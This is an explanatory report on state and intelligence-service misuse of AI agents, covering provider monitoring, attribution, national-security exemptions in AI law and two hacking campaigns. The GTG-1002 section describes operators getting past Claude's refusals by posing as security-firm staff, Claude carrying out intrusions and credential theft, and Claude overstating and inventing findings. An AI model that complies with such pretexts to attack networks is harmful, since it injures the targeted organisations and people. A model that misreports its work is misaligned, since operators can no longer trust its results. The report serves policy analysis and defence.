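# Misuse of AI agents by states and intelligence services: threats and safeguards

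## What counts as misuse of an AI agent by a state?

Governments have begun to use general-purpose AI systems for espionage, surveillance and the repression of their critics. Much of this work now involves AI agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a web browser so that they can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text how to write, translate and produce computer code. Private companies run most of the leading models, and much of what the public knows about state use comes from the reports these companies publish on customers they have caught. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, describes the operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including work it ties to Russian, Chinese,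 Iranian, Malian and Emirati state bodies or officials.

### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot's answer causes harm only if somebody acts on it, whereas an agent can take the harmful step itself. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a user who deploys malicious code written by a chatbot with an agent that hacks websites on its own. The index, which surveys 30 widely used products, counts a system as an agent only if it works with little human oversight, pursues a broad goal by breaking it into smaller ones, can change things on a computer as well as read them, and copes with vague instructions and new tasks. In practice, the second condition means at least three uses of a tool without step-by-step instructions. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) likewise stresses planning and adaptation over long sequences of actions.

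In practice, chatbots and agents overlap. Twelve of the 30 products are chat applications with tools attached, and state-linked users use AI in both ways. One surveillance company in Anthropic's cases gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked it to classify the writers, which is close to ordinary chatbot use. A Chinese police unit used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming and other computer work, to collect posts, query a government database and produce daily reports.

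### What a provider sees, and when it sees nothing

A provider is a company that runs a model and sells or gives access to it. When customers use the model over the internet, their requests and the model's replies pass through the provider's service. The provider also holds account data, such as customers' payment details and network addresses. Its usage policy sets out what customers may use its models for. The provider can enforce this policy before granting access by verifying a customer's identity, ownership and purpose (a know-your-customer check), and afterwards by inspecting requests, outputs and account data for signs of misuse (usage monitoring).

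How much data a provider keeps is partly its own choice. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days for customers who connect their own software to its models. The logs may contain requests, responses and the results of automatic classifiers, but approved customers can have their content left out. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that it will not retain requests or responses after processing, and acknowledges that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions. This is a particular difficulty with agents, because a long task can consist of steps that each look harmless.

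A provider also cannot see how a customer uses its model's output elsewhere. For example, Anthropic found an operation that wrote testimony for delivery at the UN Human Rights Council, but the company could not confirm that the testimony reached its audience.

Provider monitoring depends on the model running on the provider's service. Anyone with enough computing power and a copy of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, can run the model independently. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the developer cannot recall these weights after release, that users can remove the safeguards more easily, and that monitoring becomes harder. If a state runs a model on its own computers, cut off from the developer, the provider cannot monitor its use.

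### The kinds of state-linked actor

A state-linked actor is a government body, or a contractor or hacking group that investigators judge to be working for one. Intelligence services collect secret information for a government, at home or abroad. Police forces and security bureaus mainly watch their own population, although the Chinese bureaus in Anthropic's cases also monitored exiles and upcoming marches overseas. A contractor does commissioned work for such a body, as when Mali's state intelligence service appears to have got its new interception platform from a single independent consultant in Bamako.

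Unlike contractors, commercial surveillance vendors develop a product and offer it to many clients. Anthropic banned an account it connected to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean vendor, which was building a system probably meant for customers in the Gulf. State-sponsored hacking groups break into foreign networks on a government's behalf, and may belong to an intelligence service or work somewhat separately from it. The Russian operation in Anthropic's report matches public reporting on one such group, Midnight Blizzard.

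*Honing Cyber Attribution* points out that a state can obscure its part in an intrusion by delegating the work to outsiders. Delegation also changes the effect of a ban, because closing a vendor's accounts may delay a product for several governments, while closing a police unit's accounts affects one office.

### Misuse by whose standard?

Domestic law sets out what a state's own services may do and who must authorise it. Laws written specifically for AI often add little because a national-security exemption excludes defence, security or intelligence work from their scope. Human-rights law sets limits that do not depend on a government's own rules. The main relevant treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy and protects free expression and peaceful assembly. The provider's usage policy is a private rule that the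 customer accepts in return for access. Anthropic's policy forbids non-consensual surveillance and profiling, and any use of its services to violate civil liberties or human rights.

The Chinese police unit's work shows how these standards can conflict. The unit tracked politically sensitive incidents and a prominent dissident's account abroad, and reported daily to its supervisors. This was official work, and Anthropic's account mentions no breach of Chinese law, but the work did breach Anthropic's policy. Surveillance of peaceful critics is also hard to square with the covenant, though China has signed but not ratified it and so is not bound by its full obligations. In Mali, the work conflicted with both company policy and domestic law, which requires a court order before certain surveillance records are disclosed. The consultant designed the platform to get round that requirement.

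Espionage abroad is subject to the target country's domestic law as well as the spying state's own. A Russian intelligence officer who steals a Ukrainian official's mail commits a crime under Ukrainian law, even though the theft may be part of the officer's duties in Russia.

A usage policy can also be stricter than any law. Anthropic banned its Iranian users partly under a separate policy on the regions it serves, which would have applied to harmless work as well. Governments can also influence a provider's standards. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could exploit the techniques that shape a model's behaviour, argues that governments can use legislation to widen the definition of harmful content, possibly in the name of national security, and can compel providers to follow state-approved views. Because companies enforce their own policies, the cases they publish are primarily violations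 of those policies. Showing that a case also violates someone's rights takes a separate argument, though this is usually easy to make when a state has surveilled dissidents.

### Three routes to a model

Security specialists begin with a threat model, a statement of who might do harm, with what means and access, and against whom. Here the actors are the state-linked ones described above, and their targets range from foreign officials and exiled activists to every telephone user in a country. The chances of preventing misuse depend most on how the actor reaches the AI model.

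| Route | What the provider can see | Who can stop the use |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised customer: uses a provider's service while hiding who it is or what the work is for | Requests, outputs and account data, but not the true customer or purpose | The provider, once it notices |
| Declared customer: a government body that uses the service openly, under a contract | The customer's identity, and as much of the use as the contract and technical set-up allow | The provider, within the contract and the law; the government's own courts, legislature and inspectors |
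| Own copy: a model that the state runs on its own computers | Nothing | Only institutions within that state |

The provider is best placed to act against a disguised customer. It can close the account without anyone's permission, though it must first notice the misuse. It can often observe agents that other companies sell, because many of them run on its models. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents they surveyed rely on three families of models, OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

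When a state is a declared customer, the provider knows who the user is, and the difficulty is instead in the terms of the contract. The provider can refuse to sign or can withdraw, but the state may also be its regulator. Courts and legislatures can also intervene if they learn of the use and are independent enough to act.

A state can obtain its own copy by training a model from scratch, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, or by downloading an open-weight model. It can improve a weaker model through distillation, which means training it on another model's outputs so that it acquires that model's abilities. It could also steal a company's weights, although no confirmed case was publicly known as of December 2025, according to the same report. Outsiders cannot switch off such a copy, but they can still protect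 the targets of an operation that uses it, for example by securing their devices.

One operation may use more than one route. As a disguised customer, the Malian consultant used Claude to design and write the surveillance platform, which then ran on local models in Mali. When Anthropic banned the account, the consultant lost Claude's engineering help, but the platform stayed in service.

### What an agent adds for a state

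Little of what state-linked actors do with agents is new to intelligence work. Services kept files on dissidents and intercepted mail long before they had language models. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), which reviews abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, concludes that attackers mostly use the models to speed up existing work and rarely to carry out novel attacks. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported productivity gains in reconnaissance, deceiving targets and writing malicious software. By May, the group was describing a shift from early experiments to industrial-scale use.

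Agents most clearly save labour. According to Anthropic, a Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. Agents also let operators work in languages they don't know. One who knew no Arabic kept up a recruitment effort in Syrian dialect for several days, with Claude translating the replies as they came. Agents provide engineering skills as well, and in Mali they helped one person build a system to monitor roughly 25 million SIM cards. They also save time. The Russian group's agents rebuilt its tools whenever security products detected them, a task that used to slow such groups down.

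Even a rich service that can hire linguists and programmers has a use for agents, because its resources are finite. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on the sabotage of AI models, notes that state attackers can devote substantial resources to some targets but not to all. A rich service can afford to watch an ambassador or a well-known exile closely, but it has seldom been able to afford to watch every petitioner or every member of a congregation. Agents make it cheap to watch these people too. Some skills are also scarce at any price, at least at short notice. A trustworthy speaker of a regional dialect, for example, may take years to find or train.

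The size of these gains is uncertain. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and novel, and says they are not typical of misuse. Anthropic itself estimated how much difference AI made, and it sees only part of each operation. The cases do suggest that a state does not need the best model. Except in one case of illicit distillation, the users worked with Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its more capable Fable or Mythos class.

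### Attribution

To call any of this state misuse, someone must first establish that a state was involved. Attribution is a judgement about who is behind an operation, made with a stated degree of confidence. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, separates three meanings of the word: identifying the machine, the person who used it, and the party ultimately responsible. Technical traces may be enough to identify the machine. Identifying the responsible party also raises legal and political questions, and investigators may draw on informants, intercepted communications and the history of a conflict.

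Analysts usually express their certainty as high, moderate (or medium) or low confidence. Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, a security company's guide adapted from a US intelligence scale, defines the levels roughly as follows:

- High confidence rests on consistent, high-quality reporting from several sources, with few gaps and little potential for deception. The judgement may still be wrong.
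- Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but lacks the quality or corroboration for a higher rating.
- Low confidence means that the information is fragmented, dated or poorly corroborated, or that the sources are questionable.

Confidence is different from likelihood. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rules that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets for US intelligence agencies, define "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 percent and "almost certain" as 95 to 99 percent. Confidence describes the evidence and reasoning behind the estimate. An analyst might think it likely that a ministry ordered an operation but have low confidence in that estimate because it depends on one doubtful informant. The rules forbid putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, to avoid confusion, but some confusion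 remains. NIU (2024), a paper from the US National Intelligence University, found that most agencies agreed on the three confidence levels but not on the criteria for them, although all gave most weight to the quality of the sources. Two organisations that both report "moderate confidence" may therefore mean different things.

A confidence level may also apply to only part of an attribution. Anthropic describes an operation against Uyghurs in Syria as aligned with the Chinese government. Its low confidence applies only to the further judgement that a contractor ran the operation, rather than a state security body directly. It has medium confidence that a contractor with government clients was behind a Chinese programme for monitoring public opinion, and high confidence that two Iranian units were associated with paramilitary domestic security bodies.

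Providers have evidence for such judgements that outsiders lack, since they can read what a user asked for. One user in the religious-affairs case disclosed being an information security officer for the Chinese state. Investigators used to treat technical sophistication as a sign of a well-funded state, but Anthropic no longer considers it reliable, because individuals with an agent can now run campaigns that once required a skilled team. Governments' accusations often give outsiders little to check. *Official public political attribution of cyber operations*, a study by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that only some of them mention evidence and that few include a level of confidence or likelihood. When a state runs its own copy of a model, investigators have no provider's records to consult and must rely on traces the operation leaves elsewhere.

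## Why do AI laws seldom bind intelligence services?

Investigators who prove that a state ran an operation may still find that it broke no AI law. Sometimes the law exempts the service, as the EU's AI Act does for national-security work, or the service is outside the law's jurisdiction, like a Chinese police bureau that reads a European exile's posts from an office in China. In other cases, such as Mali's interception platform, a law does bind the service, but the service breaks it. Legislators can narrow an exemption, but they have little power over another country's spies, and when a service ignores existing law, a stronger court or inspector is needed more than a new statute.

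### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the EU's general law on AI. It bans a few uses outright, such as social scoring, and sets duties for high-risk uses, including many in policing. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, a law firm's copy of the provision on scope, gives the text of the national-security exemption in Article 2(3). It has three parts:

- The Act does not affect member states' powers over national security, whatever type of body they entrust with the work.
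- The Act does not apply to AI systems that anyone sells or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes".
- The Act does not apply to systems kept off the EU market if people in the EU use their output exclusively for those purposes.

The exemption covers private companies as well as public bodies, so a contractor that builds a surveillance tool solely for an intelligence service is also exempt. EU lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, but the wording on national security is unchanged in the consolidated text in Holistic AI's *Article 2 Scope*.

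Recital 24, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, explains how the word "exclusively" applies to systems with mixed uses. If an intelligence service's system also does law-enforcement work, even temporarily, the Act applies to that work. A vendor that sells one product for both purposes must comply with the Act, but an intelligence service may still use the product for national security without following the Act's rules. The same applies when a service uses a civilian product, such as a general-purpose agent, for security work. For example, if a member state's service uses a commercial coding agent for espionage, the Act does not govern the espionage, but the company that sells the agent keeps its own duties under the Act.

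The recital justifies the military part of the exemption by describing public international law as the more appropriate framework for lethal force and other military uses of AI. For the national-security part, it cites the special operational needs of national-security work and the EU's founding treaty, which leaves national security to each member state alone.

Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that the AI Act's national security exemption goes further than EU case law allows. In a 2020 case brought by the campaign group La Quadrature du Net, the EU's Court of Justice held that national security activities fall outside EU law only if they are purely governmental. EU law still applies when a state imposes obligations on private companies in a field that EU law covers. The AI Act exempts every type of entity, so it arguably conflicts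 with that ruling. Until someone brings a case, the European Commission and national authorities will decide how strictly to read the exemption.

They will also have to decide what national security means. The court has confined it to serious threats to a country's fundamental structures, such as terrorism, as distinct from the general and permanent risk of disorder or crime. Vogiatzoglou points out that a company can hardly apply this distinction in advance, when it puts a product on the market. Governments may also stretch the term to cover areas such as border management. Vogiatzoglou cites the scandal over Pegasus, commercial spyware for phones, as a precedent for invoking national security to avoid EU oversight.

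Vogiatzoglou nonetheless expects the exemption to matter less in practice than its wording suggests, because intelligence services depend on industry and few companies will find it profitable to build a separate product for them. This argument is more convincing for specialised surveillance software than for general-purpose agents. A service that buys a compliant agent gets a better-documented product, but the Act does not limit whom the service may watch with it.

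### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024. The preamble opposes the repressive use of AI, including "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance", and the treaty covers public authorities and private actors working for them. However, under Article 3(2), a party need not apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that they comply with international law, including human-rights law, and respect democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes national defence.

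This exemption is broader than the EU's because an activity only has to be "related to" national security, not exclusively for it. It is also softer, because a government can choose to apply the treaty to its intelligence services. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the clause a "blanket exemption", which is a fair description of its effect on the treaty's own duties of transparency, oversight and accountability. The proviso on human rights refers to a state's existing obligations but adds little to them.

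The treaty's legal force also depends on ratification. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them by Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU ratified it in May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), while the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists Canada, Israel and Japan as having signed but not ratified. The EU's ratification does not extend the treaty's rules to its members' intelligence services. The AI Act is the main EU law for implementing the treaty, and both exclude national security, according to an EU document on EU Monitor.

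### The United States: detailed rules, then a general memorandum

The United States took a different approach in October 2024, when President Joe Biden issued rules specifically for national-security agencies. In a memorandum, NSM-25 (reproduced in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, 2024), he told agencies to adopt powerful AI quickly while protecting human rights, civil liberties and privacy. The White House's accompanying *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) contained the details.

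The framework prohibited agencies from using AI to profile or track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights. It also prohibited them from inferring someone's religion, ethnicity or political identity from biometric data alone, and from issuing intelligence reports based only on AI output without warning the reader. It classed other uses as "high-impact" and allowed them with safeguards. These included labelling someone a suspected terrorist when this could affect their liberty, and deploying malicious software that could spread on its own or rewrite its code without human oversight. Before a high-impact use, an agency had to weigh the benefits against the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators and make named people accountable. It also had to protect staff who reported prohibited uses.

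These rules had limits. An agency with another reason for tracking a protester could argue that it was not acting "solely" because of the protest. The ban on tracking referred to rights under US law, so it offered little protection to foreigners abroad. The framework was also an instruction from the president's staff to the agencies, and gave outsiders no right to sue.

President Donald Trump withdrew the rules on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which includes the framework. The new memorandum forbids agencies to use AI to censor free speech or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and holds commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. It does not list prohibited or high-impact uses, so other law determines what counts as unlawful. Like its predecessor, it creates no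 enforceable rights. It ordered officials to issue a new policy on AI in national-security systems by 3 September, but they do not appear to have published one. A classified annex was due by the same date.

The privacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that nothing comparable replaces the old framework. It also criticises the memorandum for referring to the privacy of "American citizens", since constitutional protections extend to noncitizens in the United States. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of assessments by former officials Nguyen and Horowitz, is more favourable. Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, sees more continuity than change, especially in the emphasis on human accountability, but doubts whether people will trust this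 administration to carry it out. The two readings are compatible because the memorandum keeps accountability as a principle but drops the specific prohibitions.

Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, asks whether the AI company, the executive, the courts or Congress has the authority to decide what is lawful. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over contract limits has made the question urgent. Nguyen wants Congress to put the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law. In June 2026, one president's memorandum was enough to cancel another's, which supports that proposal.

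*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as a more cautious stance, after the administration had at first placed relatively few restrictions on technology firms. But a government can watch AI companies more closely and still loosen the rules for its own agencies.

### The case for exemptions and the case against

Supporters of exemptions cite secrecy, national competence and speed. A service that publishes what its AI systems do may reveal its methods to the people it is watching. But services can keep their compliance records secret and still follow the rules. The AI Act already lets police register some high-risk systems in a non-public part of an EU database. Under the 2024 US framework, departments were to publish any prohibited or high-impact categories they added, with classified annexes where necessary.

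National competence is a stronger argument within the EU, whose lawmakers had little room to regulate national security. It does not explain why the member states' own parliaments should not legislate, and it does not apply to the United States, where Congress can legislate for the intelligence agencies. It also depends on countries writing their own rules. *Artificial intelligence frameworks and regulation* (Horsley, 2024), a survey by New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, found that neither Australia nor the United Kingdom had an AI-specific law.

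The argument from speed is about competition with rival states. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the new memorandum says that NSM-25 "burdened American AI adoption". By contrast, officials in the previous administration said rules were needed partly to encourage the development of new systems and keep pace with China, according to *New AI rules for national security agencies* (Klepper, 2024). On this view, staff who know what they may do will adopt a tool sooner. The record is too short to show which view is right, because agencies had 180 days to begin following the framework's safeguards and the rescission came little more than a year after that.

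Critics reply that mistakes by these agencies do the most harm. Just Security's *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations*, written soon after a 2023 executive order on AI, gives examples from the Department of Homeland Security, which uses secret algorithms to select travellers for extra scrutiny and signed a $3.4 million contract for software to rate social media accounts for "pro-terrorist" sympathies. During the racial justice protests of 2020, the department used monitoring tools to compile dossiers on protesters and journalists. The article argues that security agencies should follow the same baseline rules as the rest of government, with narrow and public exceptions. These rules include independent evaluation and testing in real conditions, which would also help agencies avoid buying software that doesn't work.

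### Services outside the law's jurisdiction

Narrower exemptions would not help much against a foreign service. The AI Act covers foreign providers and users of AI systems whose output is used in the EU. According to its recitals, this is meant to stop companies from avoiding the law by running a system abroad and importing the results. But a Chinese bureau that monitors an exile in Paris and reports to its superiors in China uses the output in China, so the Act would not ordinarily apply.

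A Russian service that sends AI-written messages to officials in Berlin is a harder case, because the output arrives in the EU. The service could still invoke the exemption for output used exclusively for national security. The exemption does not specify whose national security counts, although the recital's reasons for it concern only the member states. The answer would have little practical effect, since European regulators cannot inspect the service's headquarters or make it pay a fine.

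### Laws for developers

Legislators have more power over the companies that make the models. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to providers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based (European Commission, *Scope and objectives*). On a plain reading, the national-security exemption does not affect these duties, because it refers to AI systems and not to the models underneath them. Several US states have also passed laws for developers of the most capable models. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe three of them.

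| Law | Timing | Main duties on developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | The European Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 | Document the model; for the most capable models, also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
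| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

These laws do not regulate how an intelligence service uses a model. The state laws also focus on disasters. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Reading a foreign minister's mail or tracking a dissident would normally fall far below that threshold. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

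The laws can still make misuse harder. A developer that protects its models well is less likely to have one stolen by a foreign service. Incident reports could alert authorities to a very large AI-run cyberattack, and a published safety framework lets outsiders judge a company against its own commitments. But the duties in the table do not include checking who a customer is, so detecting disguised customers is still largely left to company policy. The duties also do not let anyone see what a state does with a model it runs on its own computers.

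### Surveillance statutes and warrants

Older laws often bind intelligence services more tightly than AI laws do. Surveillance statutes set out when a service may intercept communications or search a device, and who must approve. In the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act generally requires a special court's approval for electronic surveillance of people inside the country. In the United Kingdom, a judge must approve a minister's decision to issue an interception warrant. These requirements apply whether a human or an AI agent reads the intercepted messages.

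Warrants are among the most enforceable limits on an intelligence service, because the service must get approval before it acts and a telephone company can refuse to help without one. But warrants mainly govern the collection of private information, whereas AI agents save the most labour in analysis. A service may need no warrant to read public posts, and it may already hold large stores of lawfully collected data that it never had the staff to examine. Foreigners abroad also usually have weaker protection.

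Data-protection law fills part of this gap in Europe. Vogiatzoglou notes that the EU's data-protection laws also exclude national security, but that the Court of Justice has kept that exclusion narrow. If a service obtains personal data from an internet company or the police, EU data-protection law and the Charter of Fundamental Rights still apply, even when the AI Act does not.

### Constitutions and human-rights courts

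Human-rights law also covers what a service does with information after collecting it. The European Convention on Human Rights has no general exemption for national security, so a government that interferes with privacy on that ground must show that the interference is lawful and necessary. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's bulk interception system had violated the right to privacy. The court required safeguards at every stage, including the selection and examination of messages, which agents can now do at low cost.

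The judgment came almost eight years after the first applicants complained, and they could bring the case only because Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, had leaked details of the programmes. Most people never learn that a service has watched them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed a constitutional challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was intercepting their communications or was certain to do so. Courts can impose strong remedies, but usually only after a leak and only on governments that accept their authority. Russia has been outside the European convention since 2022, and China has never been a party to it.

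### Inspectors and other oversight bodies

Oversight bodies can investigate without waiting for a victim to come forward. New Zealand's Inspector-General, an independent official who checks whether the country's two intelligence agencies act lawfully and properly, can access their secret records. The office put AI on its work programme for 2023/24. The first product, Horsley's paper of August 2024, surveyed AI rules and public information on how intelligence services use the technology. It found that international frameworks were mostly "soft law", such as guidelines and non-binding recommendations. It also announced a separate report on the agencies' own use of AI, which is the more demanding test of oversight. The Inspector-General can publish findings and recommend changes but cannot order an agency to stop using a system.

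An inspector can find out whether an agency has checked that its tools work. According to Just Security, the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security criticised the department in 2017 for not measuring whether five pilot programmes to monitor social media were effective. The department still continued to monitor social media in later years.

Oversight bodies also depend on the governments they examine. Just Security recommends a new body modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews US counterterrorism programmes. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed three of that board's members, leaving it without a quorum for formal decisions. An authoritarian state may have no independent inspector.

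### International law and agreed norms

The law of state responsibility determines when a government must answer to other states for an operation. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for what its own agencies do, even when they exceed their instructions. It is also responsible for what private persons do on its instructions or under its direction or control, so hiring a contractor does not remove its responsibility. The same rules apply when a state uses an AI agent, because the agent is a tool of whoever deploys it.

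A state is responsible under international law only if its operation breaches an international obligation, and no treaty generally prohibits peacetime espionage. Many lawyers think spying is unlawful only when the method breaks some other rule, for instance by causing damage in another country. Repression at home or against exiles is easier to challenge because it may breach human-rights treaties that the state has ratified.

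States have also agreed on voluntary norms for their conduct in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including some from the United States, Russia and China, recommended 11 norms, which the General Assembly endorsed. Under these norms, states should not damage other countries' critical infrastructure or knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful cyber operations, and should respect human rights online, including privacy. The norms do not prohibit espionage. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on AI that, in Horsley's summary, urges states to stop using AI tools that do not comply with human-rights law.

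Enforcement falls mainly to the injured state and its allies. International courts generally need a state's consent to hear a case against it, and Russia and China can veto measures in the UN Security Council. Governments instead use public accusations, sanctions, criminal charges and expulsions, all of which require convincing attribution. In April 2021 the United States blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service for an espionage campaign spread through SolarWinds software, imposed sanctions and expelled ten diplomats. If Midnight Blizzard, the group behind that campaign, also ran the Russian operation in Anthropic's report, these measures evidently did not deter it.

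## How have state-linked hackers used AI agents to spy?

Anthropic has described two espionage campaigns in enough detail to show how state-linked hackers divide the work between people and AI agents. One is the Russian operation, run by a group Anthropic calls GTG-20006 (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, the company's label for people who abuse AI). The earlier campaign, by GTG-1002, came to light in 2025, and Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Both groups were Anthropic customers who hid their identities.

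### GTG-1002

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it found them. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It said the victims included major technology companies and government agencies, but did not name them.

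Human operators chose the targets and entered them into software they had built around Claude Code. The software gave tasks to several copies of Claude at once and recorded their progress, so a campaign could resume days later without anyone reconstructing it. Claude surveyed the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and broke in. It then collected passwords and other credentials, used them to reach further systems, and sorted the data it found there. Claude's training should have made it refuse such work, but the operators posed as employees of legitimate security firms.

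People kept control of three decisions: whether to move from reconnaissance to a break-in, whether to use stolen credentials inside a network, and the final choice of what data to take and keep. These approvals took little time. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on finding and exploiting a weakness, while an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and giving permission. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

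Anthropic estimated from the pace and volume of requests that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work of the intrusions, and people did the rest. The figure measures the amount of work rather than its importance, since a person may choose a target in a minute and still determine the purpose of the whole operation. It also covers only what Anthropic could see, and planning meetings or months spent writing the software would leave little trace in a provider's records.

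Claude also documented each phase, which made it easy for one operator to take over from another. Anthropic found signs that the group handed its access to other teams once it had met its intelligence goals in the first intrusions. The agents may therefore have carried out only the first stage of longer operations that Anthropic could not observe.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check the results, which used up some of the time Claude had saved them. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it did not publish how many attempts failed because of them.

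### Doubts about the GTG-1002 report

Many security researchers were sceptical, and their first complaint was about evidence, since outsiders could not check most of Anthropic's account. The 13-page report contains no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses and file signatures that let other defenders look for the same intruder in their own records. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, was among those who objected to the omission. Anthropic said it attributed the attack to China with high confidence, but the report does not explain why. Anthropic also first said that the attack involved thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

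Critics also doubted that the campaign was new. Hackers automated much of their scanning long before language models existed, and GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on freely available security tools. Some argued that such tools should be easier to detect than custom-made ones. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, replied that the framework tying the tools together was the innovation. It said the campaign looked more like a research project on AI-assisted espionage than a regular intelligence operation, so common tools were to be expected. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told the news site CyberScoop that the attackers had put significant time and effort into the framework.

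That reply addresses the objection about novelty, but it fits poorly with Anthropic's conclusion that the barriers to sophisticated attacks had dropped substantially. If the framework was hard to build, only a capable group could have built it in 2025. The barrier fell further when others published similar software. By September 2026, according to Anthropic, anyone could download frameworks that reproduced much of what GTG-1002 had made, and every class of attacker the company investigated had adopted the same way of working.

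A third objection concerned the claim that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, asked in an interview with Ars Technica why the models would cooperate so well with attackers when other users got refusals and nonsense. The invented findings partly support this objection, because a model can do a large share of the work without producing a large share of the useful results.

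Several security companies and a US government agency have since answered part of the criticism by describing similar campaigns from the victims' side, without relying on Anthropic's records. Their evidence makes the account of GTG-1002 much more plausible, but it does not confirm details such as the number of intrusions or the Chinese sponsor. Anthropic now uses more cautious language, calling the campaign "suspected state-sponsored" in its 2026 report.

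### GTG-20006

Anthropic published more evidence about the second group, including indicators of compromise and the names of its malicious programs. One operator was a Russian speaker whose methods and targets were consistent with Russian state espionage. Even with the link to Midnight Blizzard, that is a weaker claim than naming a sponsor, and Anthropic gave no confidence level for it.

The group targeted more than 20 organisations, including government ministries, defence and intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and arms companies. Most were in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, with a few in the Middle East, Asia and North Africa. The group most often targeted members of Ukraine's government, armed forces and diplomatic service, and it probed the email and remote-access systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations.

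The group's second target was drone technology. It copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components and stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. It then spent several days working out how the system was built, which revealed its design, parts and suppliers, along with details of a product the company had not yet announced. A list of suppliers may be as useful to an army as the software, because it shows where an enemy's production is vulnerable.

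Other thefts ranged widely:

- The group took email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, a military education institute and a regional intergovernmental body.
- It copied Russian- and Ukrainian-language WhatsApp conversations, and its targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials.
- It gained access to the live streams of some victims' cameras.
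- It compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, in order to reach travellers connected with Ukraine.
- From a North African government technology authority, it stole more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies.

Microsoft had published its own report on the method used against hotel guests in July 2026, so that part of the account has independent support. The North African theft fits less well with a campaign about Ukraine. The group's superiors may have requested it separately, or the operators may have seen an opportunity and taken it.

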